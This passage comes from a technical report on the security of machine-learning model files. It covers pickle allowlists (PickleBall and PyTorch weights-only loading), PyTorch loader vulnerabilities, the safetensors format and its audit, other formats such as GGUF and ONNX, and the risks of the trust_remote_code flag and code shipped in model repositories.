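|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall accepted 79.8 percent of the benign models and weights-only loading accepted 62.3 percent, and neither let a malicious one run its payload. The scanners accepted more benign models but missed malicious ones, mainly because their denylists were incomplete.

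All of PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading comes from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two generations of the image-recognition library YOLO. Weights-only loading rejected all 95 of their models, and PickleBall loaded 46 of them. On the other twelve libraries, weights-only loading accepted every model, while PickleBall failed on two, which loaded correctly and then opened a second pickle that its policy didn't cover.

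YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. They refer to the same class sometimes as `yolov5.models.common.Conv` and sometimes as `models.common.Conv`, and the policy contained only the longer name. This mismatch looks fixable. In most of the remaining failures, the program did use training records that had been replaced by a stub, so the stub raised its exception. Kellas and colleagues also ran the successfully loaded models that contained stubs on much larger sets of test inputs, and none of them accessed a stub.

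The policies blocked all 84 malicious models because each used functions that no library's policy permitted, such as `eval` and the function that passes commands to the operating system. This shows that the policies exclude what attackers currently use, but not whether they would stop an attacker who studied a policy and designed a file to comply with it.

PickleBall added an average of 2.62 percent to the time spent unpickling, with a median of 0.42 milliseconds per model. Both measurements used the Python implementation of the pickle machine, not the optimised C implementation, so the slowdown relative to a normal load may be larger. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library needs a new one only when its code changes.

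PickleBall guarantees that it will block every call that a model of the expected class doesn't need, if its analysis has correct information about the library's types. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't have perfect information about Python code. For their tests, they edited between about 10 and 100 lines of source code by hand in each of five libraries so that the tool could process them. They also borrowed PyTorch's weights-only allowlist for PyTorch's own modules, many of which are written in C, which the tool can't analyze. The user also has to know which class the file should contain, and the library itself has to be trustworthy.

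### A correct policy and a faulty interpreter

An allowlist specifies which callables a file may use, but the interpreter that reads the file and applies the list can have bugs of its own. Both of the serious flaws in weights-only loading were in the interpreter, so a better allowlist would not have prevented them.

The first, CVE-2025-32434, let a file bypass the restricted machine. `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript archives, a separate PyTorch format that stores a model's computation as code together with its weights. Zhou and Song (2025) reported in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the hacking conference DEF CON, that it accepted them even when the caller had set `weights_only=True`. The archive went to the TorchScript engine, where the pickle allowlist had no effect, and Zhou and Song found vulnerabilities there that let them execute code. PickleBall would presumably not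 have helped, since it replaces only Python's pickle module.

GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), the advisory for this flaw, rates it critical and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Restricted mode was introduced in version 1.13, so earlier versions lacked this protection altogether. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by refusing to load TorchScript archives in restricted mode.

Many installations can't upgrade easily. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user tied to that version asked how to apply the fix to it. The reply was that a backport probably made no sense and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do in general. But the restricted mode is meant for loading untrusted models.

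In the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, the restricted unpickler did read the file, but a file that complied with the allowlist could still corrupt memory. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes.

One flaw was a missing check on the SETITEM and SETITEMS instructions, which store values in a dictionary. The unpickler checked that it appended only to lists, but in the 2.6 source it ran SETITEM on whatever object was on the stack. If that object was a tensor, the instruction wrote numbers into raw memory, outside Python's usual protections.

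The other was a size mismatch. PyTorch didn't properly check each storage's element count in the pickle against the data in the archive. If a malicious archive pairs a large count with a tiny file, the resulting tensor extends past the end of its memory, and reading or writing it accesses whatever lies beyond. An attacker who controls such writes may be able to take over the process, even though the file contains no forbidden callable.

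Ji'an Zhou, who found the first flaw, also received credit for this one. Version 2.10.0 fixed it, and all earlier versions are vulnerable. Anyone who upgraded to 2.6 for the new default and stopped there has the safer policy but still runs the flawed interpreter. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which are packaged in two releases of that Linux distribution, as vulnerable.

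Two later reports describe similar flaws. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a size mismatch that the security company Cato Networks reported to Meta in December 2025. Meta closed the report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after GitHub published its advisory. The cause matches the second half of CVE-2026-24747, so this is probably the same flaw, but Cherny doesn't say whether version 2.10.0 fixes it. Comparitech's newsletter item *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* summarises a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which researchers used TorchScript files to reach a memory flaw despite `weights_only=True`, and demonstrated the attack on a live deployment of the search software OpenSearch. The item doesn't give the PyTorch version. If the deployment ran a version before 2.6, the attack used the route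 already described in CVE-2025-32434. If it ran 2.6 or later, the fix was incomplete.

### Permitted callables in unintended combinations

Even if the interpreter has no bugs and the allowlist contains no obviously dangerous function, a file can still call the permitted functions in any order and with any arguments. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't insert new code into a program reuses functions from its standard library. They know of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only loading, but they leave open whether one is possible.

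PyTorch's default list offers an attacker fairly little. Its functions build tensors and simple containers, and none is meant to open a file or start a program. The entry for tensor subclasses may be the riskiest-looking, because it calls a function it receives as an argument. This is safe only if the file can't obtain a function from outside the list.

Each addition to the allowlist can therefore change what the existing entries can do. Some functions look harmless but start a second load, such as NumPy's `load`, which reads arrays. Three of the malicious models in the PickleBall tests used dynamic operations of this sort to bring in a further payload. A user who allowlisted `load` to get past an error message could again allow the kind of attack that the restriction had blocked.

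NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, part of the documentation for its Megatron Core training library, describes a defence against this problem. PyTorch's internal function `_load_from_bytes` treats bytes inside a pickle as another saved object and loads them. Megatron Core's version applies `weights_only=True` to this inner load, so the restriction covers both levels. The library also has a newer restricted loader, `SafeUnpickler`, for the extra state that accompanies models trained with 8-bit numbers. Its allowlist contains only the types that the corresponding saving function can produce. PickleBall uses much the same idea, but here it is applied by hand to one small kind of data, so a person can check every entry.

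Research on attacking allowlists has so far produced more methods than results. *Pain Pickle*, a 2022 study cited by Kellas and colleagues, collected common mistakes in developers' restricted loaders and devised attacks that exploit them. One mistake is to let a file start from a permitted object and look up attributes of attributes until it reaches something dangerous. PickleBall and weights-only loading both prevent this. Against such loaders, the study's method amounts to reading the allowlist by hand. Liu and colleagues automated the search for useful callables, but they applied it to scanners' denylists rather than allowlists.

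The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few people seem to have looked for them and attackers have had easier routes. PyTorch's default allowlist is short enough that a specialist could plausibly review all of it. But PickleBall's policies in the tests permitted at least 61 calls and between 767 and 1,816 imports, and nobody has checked all the ways those might combine.

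## File formats that hold only tensors

With an allowlist, someone has to work out what the permitted callables can do in combination. The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files cannot refer to a callable.

### The layout

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which follows as JSON text. The rest of the file is a buffer that holds the tensors' numbers one after another.

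For each tensor, the header gives a name and three entries. `dtype` is the type of number, `shape` is the size of each dimension, and `data_offsets` gives the positions in the buffer where the tensor's bytes begin and end. The header may also have a `__metadata__` entry for free-form text labels.

Suppose a file holds one 2 by 2 tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers, named `w`, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Its header is:

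```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The header is 57 bytes long. The four numbers take up 4 bytes each, so the offsets run from 0 to 16 and the file needs 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes. When the library writes the file, it pads the header with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes, which makes the header 64 bytes and the file 88.

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The header length, 64 |
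| 8–64 | The JSON text |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces |
| 72–87 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The format stores tables row by row and has no strides. Counting from zero, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of `w` starts at byte 72 + 4(2*i* + *j*), so the 3 starts at byte 80. Each byte of the buffer belongs to only one tensor, so two tensors can't share a storage as they can in a PyTorch checkpoint.

A program can read the header first and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open language model, onto eight graphics processors from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. Some developers who had never worried about pickle probably adopted the format for its speed.

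### What the loader checks

The source code of the reference parser, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, contains these checks:

| Check | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes | A huge header that exhausts memory while the program parses it |
| The header ends inside the file | Reads beyond the end of the file |
| The header is valid JSON with the expected entries | Malformed descriptions, such as a metadata value that isn't text |
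| The first tensor starts at 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ends | Data hidden in gaps, and many tensors that point to the same bytes and so take up far more memory than the file |
| Each tensor's shape and number type match its byte range | A tensor that extends past its own data |
| The size calculation doesn't overflow | A shape so large that its computed size wraps round to a small number |
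| The last tensor ends where the file ends | Appended data and truncated files |

PyTorch's restricted unpickler didn't properly check tensor sizes against the data, which was one of the two flaws in CVE-2026-24747. Even a proper check can give the wrong answer if the size calculation overflows. A computer stores a size in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit wraps around like a car's odometer. If sizes had only 8 bits, the largest would be 255, and 65 numbers of 4 bytes each would appear to need 4 bytes instead of 260. Real sizes usually have 64 bits, but an attacker who chooses the tensor's shape can still exceed the limit. The reference parser checks each multiplication and rejects the file if one overflows.

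Because the tensors must fill the buffer exactly, an attacker can't make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats, by appending a second file. ZIP readers accept files with other data in front of the archive, so without this rule one program could load a file as safetensors while another opened it as a ZIP-based model. The rule also prevents the trick found in Düzgün's scan, where an uploader appended a trojan to GGUF files. An attacker can still store a program's bytes as the numbers of a tensor, but loading the tensor doesn't run them.

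The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have commented out the line in the parser that would enforce this. A header with a space before the brace should therefore still load. This is harmless in itself, but a stricter parser would reject the same file.

The format guarantees that a correct parser executes nothing chosen by the file's author. The author chooses the tensors' names, shapes and numbers, and picks the number types from a fixed list. The parser only checks these and creates the tensors. The guarantee doesn't cover what a program later does with the tensors, or whether the numbers make sense. For instance, the parser accepts infinities and "not a number" values.

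### The audit

Before making safetensors a default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports the results. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the library's Rust code and Python bindings. They read the code, ran automated checkers, and used random tensors to test whether saving and then loading returned the same data. They wanted to know whether a malicious file could run code or crash the program, and whether the specification was precise enough for two parsers to agree on every file.

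The auditors reported ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. Several of the checks in the table exist because of this audit. The version they examined didn't compare the offsets with the length of the file, so they could build safetensors files that were also valid PDF, ZIP, Keras or TFRecords files. The PDF of their report is also a valid ZIP archive containing examples of all four.

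The size calculation could overflow too. In this library both errors led to a crash rather than corrupted memory, because Rust checks array bounds while the program runs and the core library had no code that bypassed those checks. The auditors rated the library's memory safety strong but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation weak. Its tests covered over 87 percent of the lines but rarely included malicious input.

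Another finding was that the JSON standard doesn't specify how to handle duplicate keys. The reference parser rejected headers with duplicate keys, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last value and a popular Go reader keeps the first. The same file could therefore load as different models in different programs, and a scanner might approve one model while the user loads the other.

By late April Hugging Face had resolved nine of the findings, though not always by changing the code. For duplicate keys it changed the documentation, which now forbids them but warns that "not all parsers may respect this". It left open only the finding about tensors with no entries, which PyTorch itself produces. The auditors also advised replacing JSON with a binary header and adding an identifying signature and a version number, but the current format still has none of these.

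EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but notes that the absence of flaws can't be proven. The title claims slightly more than two people could establish in a week. The developers have since changed the code, for example to handle numbers smaller than a byte. In a second review, listed on the package index Lib.rs, Andrew Brown of the Wasmtime project concluded that version 0.3.3 would not introduce a serious vulnerability into software exposed to untrusted input.

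A parser this small looks like a good candidate for formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for safetensors. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes EverParse, a tool that generates verified parsers from descriptions of binary formats. Web requests are text, so EverParse needed a separate verified program in front of it to handle them. The safetensors header is JSON, which is also text, so the binary header that the auditors recommended would probably make a proof easier.

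Even if a parser were proved correct, its users would still have to trust the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how testing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.

### Parser bugs, leftover pickles and conversion

A safetensors reader may leave out some of the format's checks. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a C++ reader that multiplied a tensor's dimensions without testing for overflow. A malicious 128-byte file passed its validation, and a program that then relied on the shape could access memory past the end of its buffer. The reference parser rejects the same file, so a user who relies on the format's guarantee has to know which parser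 reads the file.

Rust doesn't prevent the mistake by itself, because release builds don't check for integer overflow by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55093* (2026) describes the same error in tract-nnef, a Rust library that reads tensors in another format, NNEF. According to RustSec, a database of Rust vulnerabilities, a malicious file could expose nearby memory or crash the program, but nobody demonstrated code execution.

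Software that reads pickle checkpoints without Python can have memory bugs too. OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) describes one in stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ program for generating images, which mishandled pickle's GLOBAL instruction. Reading the instruction could corrupt memory even without calling the function it named.

Many repositories hold the same model as both safetensors and pickle files because their owners keep the pickle for older software. `from_pretrained` prefers the safetensors file, but another tool may open the pickle. If a loader falls back to pickle when it finds no safetensors file, an attacker can upload only a malicious pickle. Callers who want a guarantee that loading the weights won't run code therefore have to treat a missing safetensors file as an error.

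Converting a pickle checkpoint requires reading it first. At the time of the audit, Hugging Face's conversion script loaded the checkpoint with `torch.load`, extracted the state dict and saved it as safetensors. The script didn't set `weights_only=True`, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the computer doing the conversion. The script's documentation correctly called the new file safe but didn't mention the danger of making it. After the audit, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. A safer converter would use weights-only loading or a reader such as ztensor, and would preferably run on an isolated machine.

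A public conversion service takes this risk with every file that strangers submit. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security startup, demonstrated an attack on safetensors that began with a malicious PyTorch model. An attacker who controls a converter can change the weights it writes. The format's checks don't detect the change because the output is still a valid safetensors file that executes nothing. To detect it, a user would have to compare the tensors with a trusted copy.

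A tensor-only file can still hold weights that a developer has deliberately trained to misbehave, because the parser reads them like any other numbers. A safe weights file also doesn't protect the user if the architecture needs Python from the repository, and refusing to run that Python isn't always enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports flaws that let malicious repositories run code even though the library had a setting to prevent it.

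### Other formats

Some formats store a model's computation along with its weights. This makes the model easier to move between programs but gives the file's author more influence over what the loader does.

| Format | Contents | What the file's author can make the software do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors and their descriptions | Create tensors | The checks above |
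| GGUF | Tensors, settings and often a chat template | Create tensors, select a built-in architecture and run the template | Size checks, and a restricted template engine in the C++ runtimes |
| ONNX | A graph of operations, with weights | Run standard operations and read weights from other files | Custom operations need a library that the user supplies |
| TorchScript | The model's code, with weights | Run that code in PyTorch's TorchScript engine | `torch.load` refuses it in restricted mode from version 2.6 |
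| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, with weights | Run TensorFlow operations, some of which access files | Isolation, since TensorFlow treats models as programs |
| Keras | A description of the layers, with weights and sometimes Python functions | Build layers and run the saved functions | A safe mode, on by default, that refuses saved Python functions |

GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, is the closest to safetensors. The main risk when loading a GGUF file is a bug in the parser. llama.cpp, a popular C++ program that reads the format, has had several. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes an overflow that let a malicious file bypass memory checks in versions before b7824. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27940* describes another flaw, fixed in version b8146, in which the program reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the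 end of that space.

ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX file can't hold more than 2 GB, so a large model refers to a separate weights file, as mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* explains. The loader then has to check that the reference doesn't point outside the model's folder.

Kellas and colleagues write that ONNX and SavedModel permit operations that attackers could abuse in some settings, but know of no real attacks. They group TorchScript and HDF5, the file format of older Keras models, with pickle as formats that can run code during loading. Promptfoo, which makes a model scanner, found a demonstration file in TFLite, TensorFlow's format for phones and small devices, with operations for reading files, writing files and running Python. These operations only work if the program that loads the file supports them, so the risk depends on the runtime as well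 as the format.

The amount of code behind a format also matters. Hugging Face lists about 400 lines for safetensors and 210,000 for HDF5, in a comparison that its developer calls "very personal and probably biased". The safetensors count looks out of date, since its main source file now has more than 600 lines, including comments, but HDF5 is still far larger.

### The PyTorch Foundation and adoption

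Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, on 8 April 2026, though the project's page, PyTorch's *Safetensors*, dates Hugging Face's contribution to March. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day, and existing files and programs work as before. Luc Georges, one of the two, and a Hugging Face colleague call the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

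PyTorch's `torch.save` still uses pickle by default. Hugging Face said in April that it was working with the PyTorch team so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core" for saving models, but gave no date. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, reported on 4 December that PyTorch had reached version 2.15 and planned 2.16 before the end of the year. Changing the default would probably do more to reduce the number of new pickle files than further advice to users.

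Leading developers have largely switched to safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for encrypted weights files, notes that many state-of-the-art models now come in the format by default. In April 2026 Hugging Face called it the default format for distributing models on its hub, used by "tens of thousands of models". That figure is strangely low for a hub with around 3 million models, and it doesn't show what share of them still use pickle. The best figures on pickle use come from the survey by Kellas and colleagues, which found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle in March 2025.

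### Why old checkpoints persist

A published checkpoint stays in its original format unless someone converts it, and its owner may no longer maintain it. The need for compatibility with older software also slows the switch to safetensors. In 2023 EleutherAI said that the transformers library would wait a few months before saving in safetensors by default, so that enough users would have software that could read the new files.

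Developers also still create new pickle files. Kellas and colleagues cite familiarity with PyTorch and problems converting between formats as reasons. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) suggests that the format's restriction to numbers may discourage some developers. They may want a training program to save Python objects that record its settings and progress, so that it can resume after a crash. With safetensors, they have to put these objects in a separate file or leave them out.

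Libraries therefore keep the code that reads old checkpoints, along with any flaws in it. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes one such flaw in PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face library for image recognition, where loading a malicious checkpoint could run code. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2026, almost three years after the safetensors audit, and version 1.0.26 fixed it.

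## Python code shipped in model repositories

A safetensors file holds a model's numbers but not the calculation that uses them. For a layer with one weight, *W* = 2, and one bias, *b* = −6, the input *x* = 1 gives −4 under the formula *Wx + b* and 0 under *max(0, Wx + b)*, which many networks use instead. Both formulas need the same two numbers, so nobody can tell from those numbers which one the developer used. Some parts of a model have no trained weights at all. Llama, for instance, encodes a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the position.

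According to Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models*, developers can publish their code along with a new model so that anyone can use the model, even if the transformers library doesn't yet contain its architecture. Callers permit this remote model code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face uses the same flag in Diffusers, its library for image generators. vLLM, a program for serving language models, wraps the loader that transformers uses.

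### A load, step by step

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* uses ResNet, an image-recognition network, as its example. The developer writes two Python files: `configuration_resnet.py` defines a class for the model's settings, and `modeling_resnet.py` defines its layers. An `auto_map` entry in `config.json` connects these classes to the library's loading commands:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
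  "AutoModelForImageClassification":
    "modeling_resnet.ResnetModelForImageClassification"
}
```

The text before each dot is a file name, and the text after it is the name of a class in that file. The library's source code (Hugging Face, 2021, with later revisions) handles a load with the flag set to `True` as follows.

1. The library downloads `config.json` and notes which commit it came from.
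2. It finds the `auto_map` entry and checks that the caller permits repository code.
3. It downloads `configuration_resnet.py`, lists the packages that the file needs, and tries to import each one from the user's machine.
4. It copies the file into a cache folder for that repository and commit, along with any other repository files that it imports.
5. It runs the file and takes the class `ResnetConfig` from the result.
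6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for `modeling_resnet.py`, which gives it the model's class.
7. It calls the `from_pretrained` method of that class, which builds the model and reads the weights.

If a package is missing at step 3, the load stops with an error message that includes a `pip install` command. The package names in that command come from the repository author's file, so a user who pastes it into a terminal installs whatever software the author listed, regardless of the trust flag.

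The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a user who refuses the code shouldn't end up with a copy of it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, confirms in its notice *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) that the ordinary loading commands ask for consent before saving code. However, the library wrote custom text-generation code to the cache before asking. CERT/CC later listed versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as affected.

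### Importing a file runs it

Python has no way to read a class definition without executing it. A `class` statement is an instruction that creates a class when Python reaches it, and importing a file means running all its instructions from top to bottom. This configuration file shows the effect:

```python
from transformers import PreTrainedConfig

print("This file is running")

class TinyConfig(PreTrainedConfig):
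    model_type = "tiny"
```

The message appears at step 5, before the class exists and before the library has opened the weights. Any Python statement could replace `print`. The library looks for the class only after the whole file has run, so a file without the right class still runs before the load fails. The fake Llama model of November 2026 used this method.

`AutoConfig.from_pretrained` fetches only a model's settings, such as its number of layers, and not its weights. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* warns that it still executes code from the hub when `trust_remote_code` is set to `True`.

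The author can also influence step 7. The repository's class normally inherits its `from_pretrained` method from the library, but the author can override it. The new method could load a pickle without restrictions even if the same folder contains a safetensors file. The guarantees of safetensors and weights-only loading therefore apply only when code the user already trusts reads the weights.

### What each setting does

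The flag has three possible states, and the result also depends on whether the library has its own version of the architecture. The class-selection code, also by Hugging Face (2021), leads to these outcomes for a repository that includes Python:

| Caller's setting | The library has its own version | The library has none |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | Runs the repository's code | Runs the repository's code |
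| `False` | Uses the library's version | Stops with an error |
| Not set | Uses the library's version | Asks the user |

These are the intended outcomes, but flaws such as the one described in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* have let repository code run regardless of the flag. The official documentation gives `False` as the default, but the source code treats an unset flag differently from `False`, since only an unset flag can trigger a question to the user.

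In the top row, DeepSeek-R1's repository defines a class called `DeepseekV3Config`, but transformers now has its own version. A user who leaves the flag out should therefore get code reviewed by the library's maintainers. A user who copies the older command, with the flag set to `True`, still gets the repository's code, because the flag, though named as a permission, also selects that code over the library's. The model may well behave the same either way.

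When the library does prompt the user, it prints a link to the repository and waits 15 seconds for an answer. Nobody can review a neural network's source code in that time, so a careful user has to let the load fail, read the files, and start again. The prompt also suggests setting `trust_remote_code=True` to skip the question next time. In a non-interactive program, loading fails with an error message that recommends the same argument.

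The `trust_remote_code` flag also covers code in local folders. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, a change from June 2026, extended this requirement to custom text-generation code, which the library had previously run from local folders without the flag. Users who download a repository before loading it must therefore still opt in to running its code.

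### Trusting an author, a repository or a commit

Hugging Face's early documentation presented the flag as a way for users to confirm that they had read the code and trusted the model's author. Current documentation reserves it for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read. In its security policy, Hugging Face asks users to "always" verify the modeling files. These conditions require users to judge both people and files.

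Trusting an author means expecting that person or company not to publish malicious code, now or in the future. This trust is misplaced if an attacker takes over the account. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge confirms identity and doesn't reflect a security audit.

Trusting a repository means trusting everyone who can change it, now or later. A commit fixes the content of every file in the repository, so one person can read the code and others can rely on that reading if they load the same commit. Without a fixed commit, the code that runs may differ from the code that was read.

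The `trust_remote_code` flag is either true or false, and it applies to whatever files the repository's name leads to at the time of the call. To limit their permission to the files they have read, callers also need to pass the `revision` argument.

### Pinning the code

`revision` accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash. Its default is `main`, the branch where owners normally publish changes. Hugging Face recommends pinning a custom model to one commit, whose hash users can copy from the repository's history. Such a load looks like this:

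```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/new-model",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Without the `revision` argument, the same command can run different code tomorrow. If the owner has changed a Python file, the library downloads the new version, prints a warning to double-check it for "any added malicious code", and then runs it. The code has probably finished by the time a user has read the warning.

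The warning also depends on the caller omitting `revision`. A caller who passes `revision="main"` gets the same changing code without a warning, because the library checks only whether the argument has a value. Owners can also move tags to other commits, so only a commit hash is dependable.

Pinning one repository can also leave code in a second repository unpinned. An `auto_map` entry may put a repository name before the file name, as in `sgugger/my-bert-model--modeling.MyBertModel`. Suppose a user pins repository A to a commit they have reviewed, and A's configuration refers to code in repository B. The library loads B's code from `main` instead of applying A's revision, which doesn't exist in B. B's owner can then change what the user runs without any change to A. To prevent this, the caller has to pass a commit from B as a separate argument, `code_revision`.

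Such arrangements can arise innocently. If a developer writes the repository's full name into `auto_map` and someone else copies the repository, the copy's configuration still refers to the original. The consent question mentions the second repository, but a caller who has set the flag to `True` never sees the question.

Adapters can extend the permission to a second repository. An adapter is a small set of weight changes for a larger base model. When a user with the PEFT package installed loads an adapter's repository, the library reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration and loads that model's repository with the same trust flag. The user may therefore run Python from a repository that the adapter's author chose.

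A correct pin still leaves gaps:

- The packages that the code imports come from the user's machine and can change independently.
- The code can download and run more files once it starts.
- If the cache already holds a file for the pinned commit, the library uses it without comparing it to the published one. Someone who can write to the cache can therefore change the code under a correct commit hash.

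The library hashes the Python files, but uses the hashes only to decide whether to run a file again within the same process.

### How common repository code is

Siddiq and colleagues made the first large cross-platform survey of code that runs when a model loads. They started from a list of 15 hubs and kept the five that were public, allowed bulk retrieval and could load models with custom code. The five were Hugging Face; ModelScope, run by Alibaba; OpenCSG, another Chinese hub; OpenMMLab, a computer-vision project; and PyTorch Hub, which loads models from code repositories on GitHub.

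| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

On the three large hubs, the survey counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or a Python file whose name suggested custom model code, such as one beginning with `modeling_`. Some of these files may not be used when the model loads, so the counts could be somewhat high. The survey counted repositories, not downloads, so the 1.74 percent share, which includes DeepSeek-R1, doesn't show how often people run repository code. On Hugging Face, 64.4 percent of the models with custom code generate text.

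The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 3,405 in January 2025 and a peak of 4,898 in April. It had fallen to 1,258 by August. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peaks to major model releases (DeepSeek-R1 in January, Llama 4 and Qwen3 in April) and the variants people made from them. This seems plausible for January. But Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of that month's total, and some of the variants they mention are GGUF files, which need no Python.

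OpenCSG gained 1,013 such repositories in June 2024 and 3,863 in August 2024, together about four-fifths of its total. It gained only a handful in the month after each jump. Siddiq and colleagues trace the August spike to a feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk. The five hubs have about 46,000 such repositories in total, but some are probably copies of one another.

### What the code analysis found

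The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them training scripts or leftovers that are not used when loading a model. To find the relevant ones, Siddiq and colleagues started with the files that the loading library opens first and traced which functions and files these could reach. This left 67,009 files, or 52 percent. Such tracing can miss imports that a program chooses while running, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

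They then ran four tools on these files. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming, and YARA looks for text or bytes that match known malware. The table gives the share of repositories in which each tool reported at least one finding.

| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
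| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | 0% | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | 0% | 11.53% |

Most of the findings are code smells, signs of careless programming that are not necessarily exploitable. On Hugging Face, 78 percent of Bandit's findings concern `assert`, a statement that stops a program when a condition is false. Python skips these statements in its optimised mode, so developers shouldn't use them for security checks, but in a model file they mostly catch programming mistakes. Semgrep's most common finding, at 42 percent, is NumPy used inside PyTorch code, which is an efficiency and compatibility issue.

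Two other large groups of alerts look like false positives. Bandit reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, and 98 percent of CodeQL's alerts there, 34,132 in all, warn that an attacker might guess a secret by timing a comparison. Both tools rely partly on variable names to recognise secrets, and "token" is a common name for a login credential. Tokenizer code also constantly assigns and compares tokens, but these are fragments of text. This would explain the high counts, though Siddiq and colleagues don't discuss it.

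YARA's results are even weaker evidence of malware. On Hugging Face, 83 percent of its matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. The next most common were for signs that a program checks for a virtual machine, which malware sometimes does to avoid analysis. Siddiq and colleagues write in their results that these matches don't confirm malicious behaviour, but call them "malicious code" in their conclusion. They did not confirm that any repository was malicious.

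On Hugging Face, Semgrep flagged 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, and Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from the hub as unsafe. Code that downloads without a pinned revision can bring in files that no reviewer of the original commit has seen. On PyTorch Hub, Bandit's largest category, with 42 findings, was operating-system commands that an attacker might be able to alter.

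Even these findings cover only vulnerabilities that an honest author left by mistake and someone else could exploit. A hostile author doesn't need a vulnerability, because the caller has already agreed to run the file. A clean report from such a tool is therefore a poor reason to set the flag to `True`.

### How the hubs compare

Siddiq and colleagues compared the hubs' safeguards as of October 2025. Hugging Face had the most. It scanned uploads automatically and displayed warnings on the pages of models that include code, although the sample commands on those pages carried no warning about the flag. ModelScope warned users only after the download. The researchers found no scanning or specific warnings about repository code in OpenCSG's documentation. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution before publishing it, which is feasible for 16 repositories. None of the five hubs isolated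 custom code while it ran.

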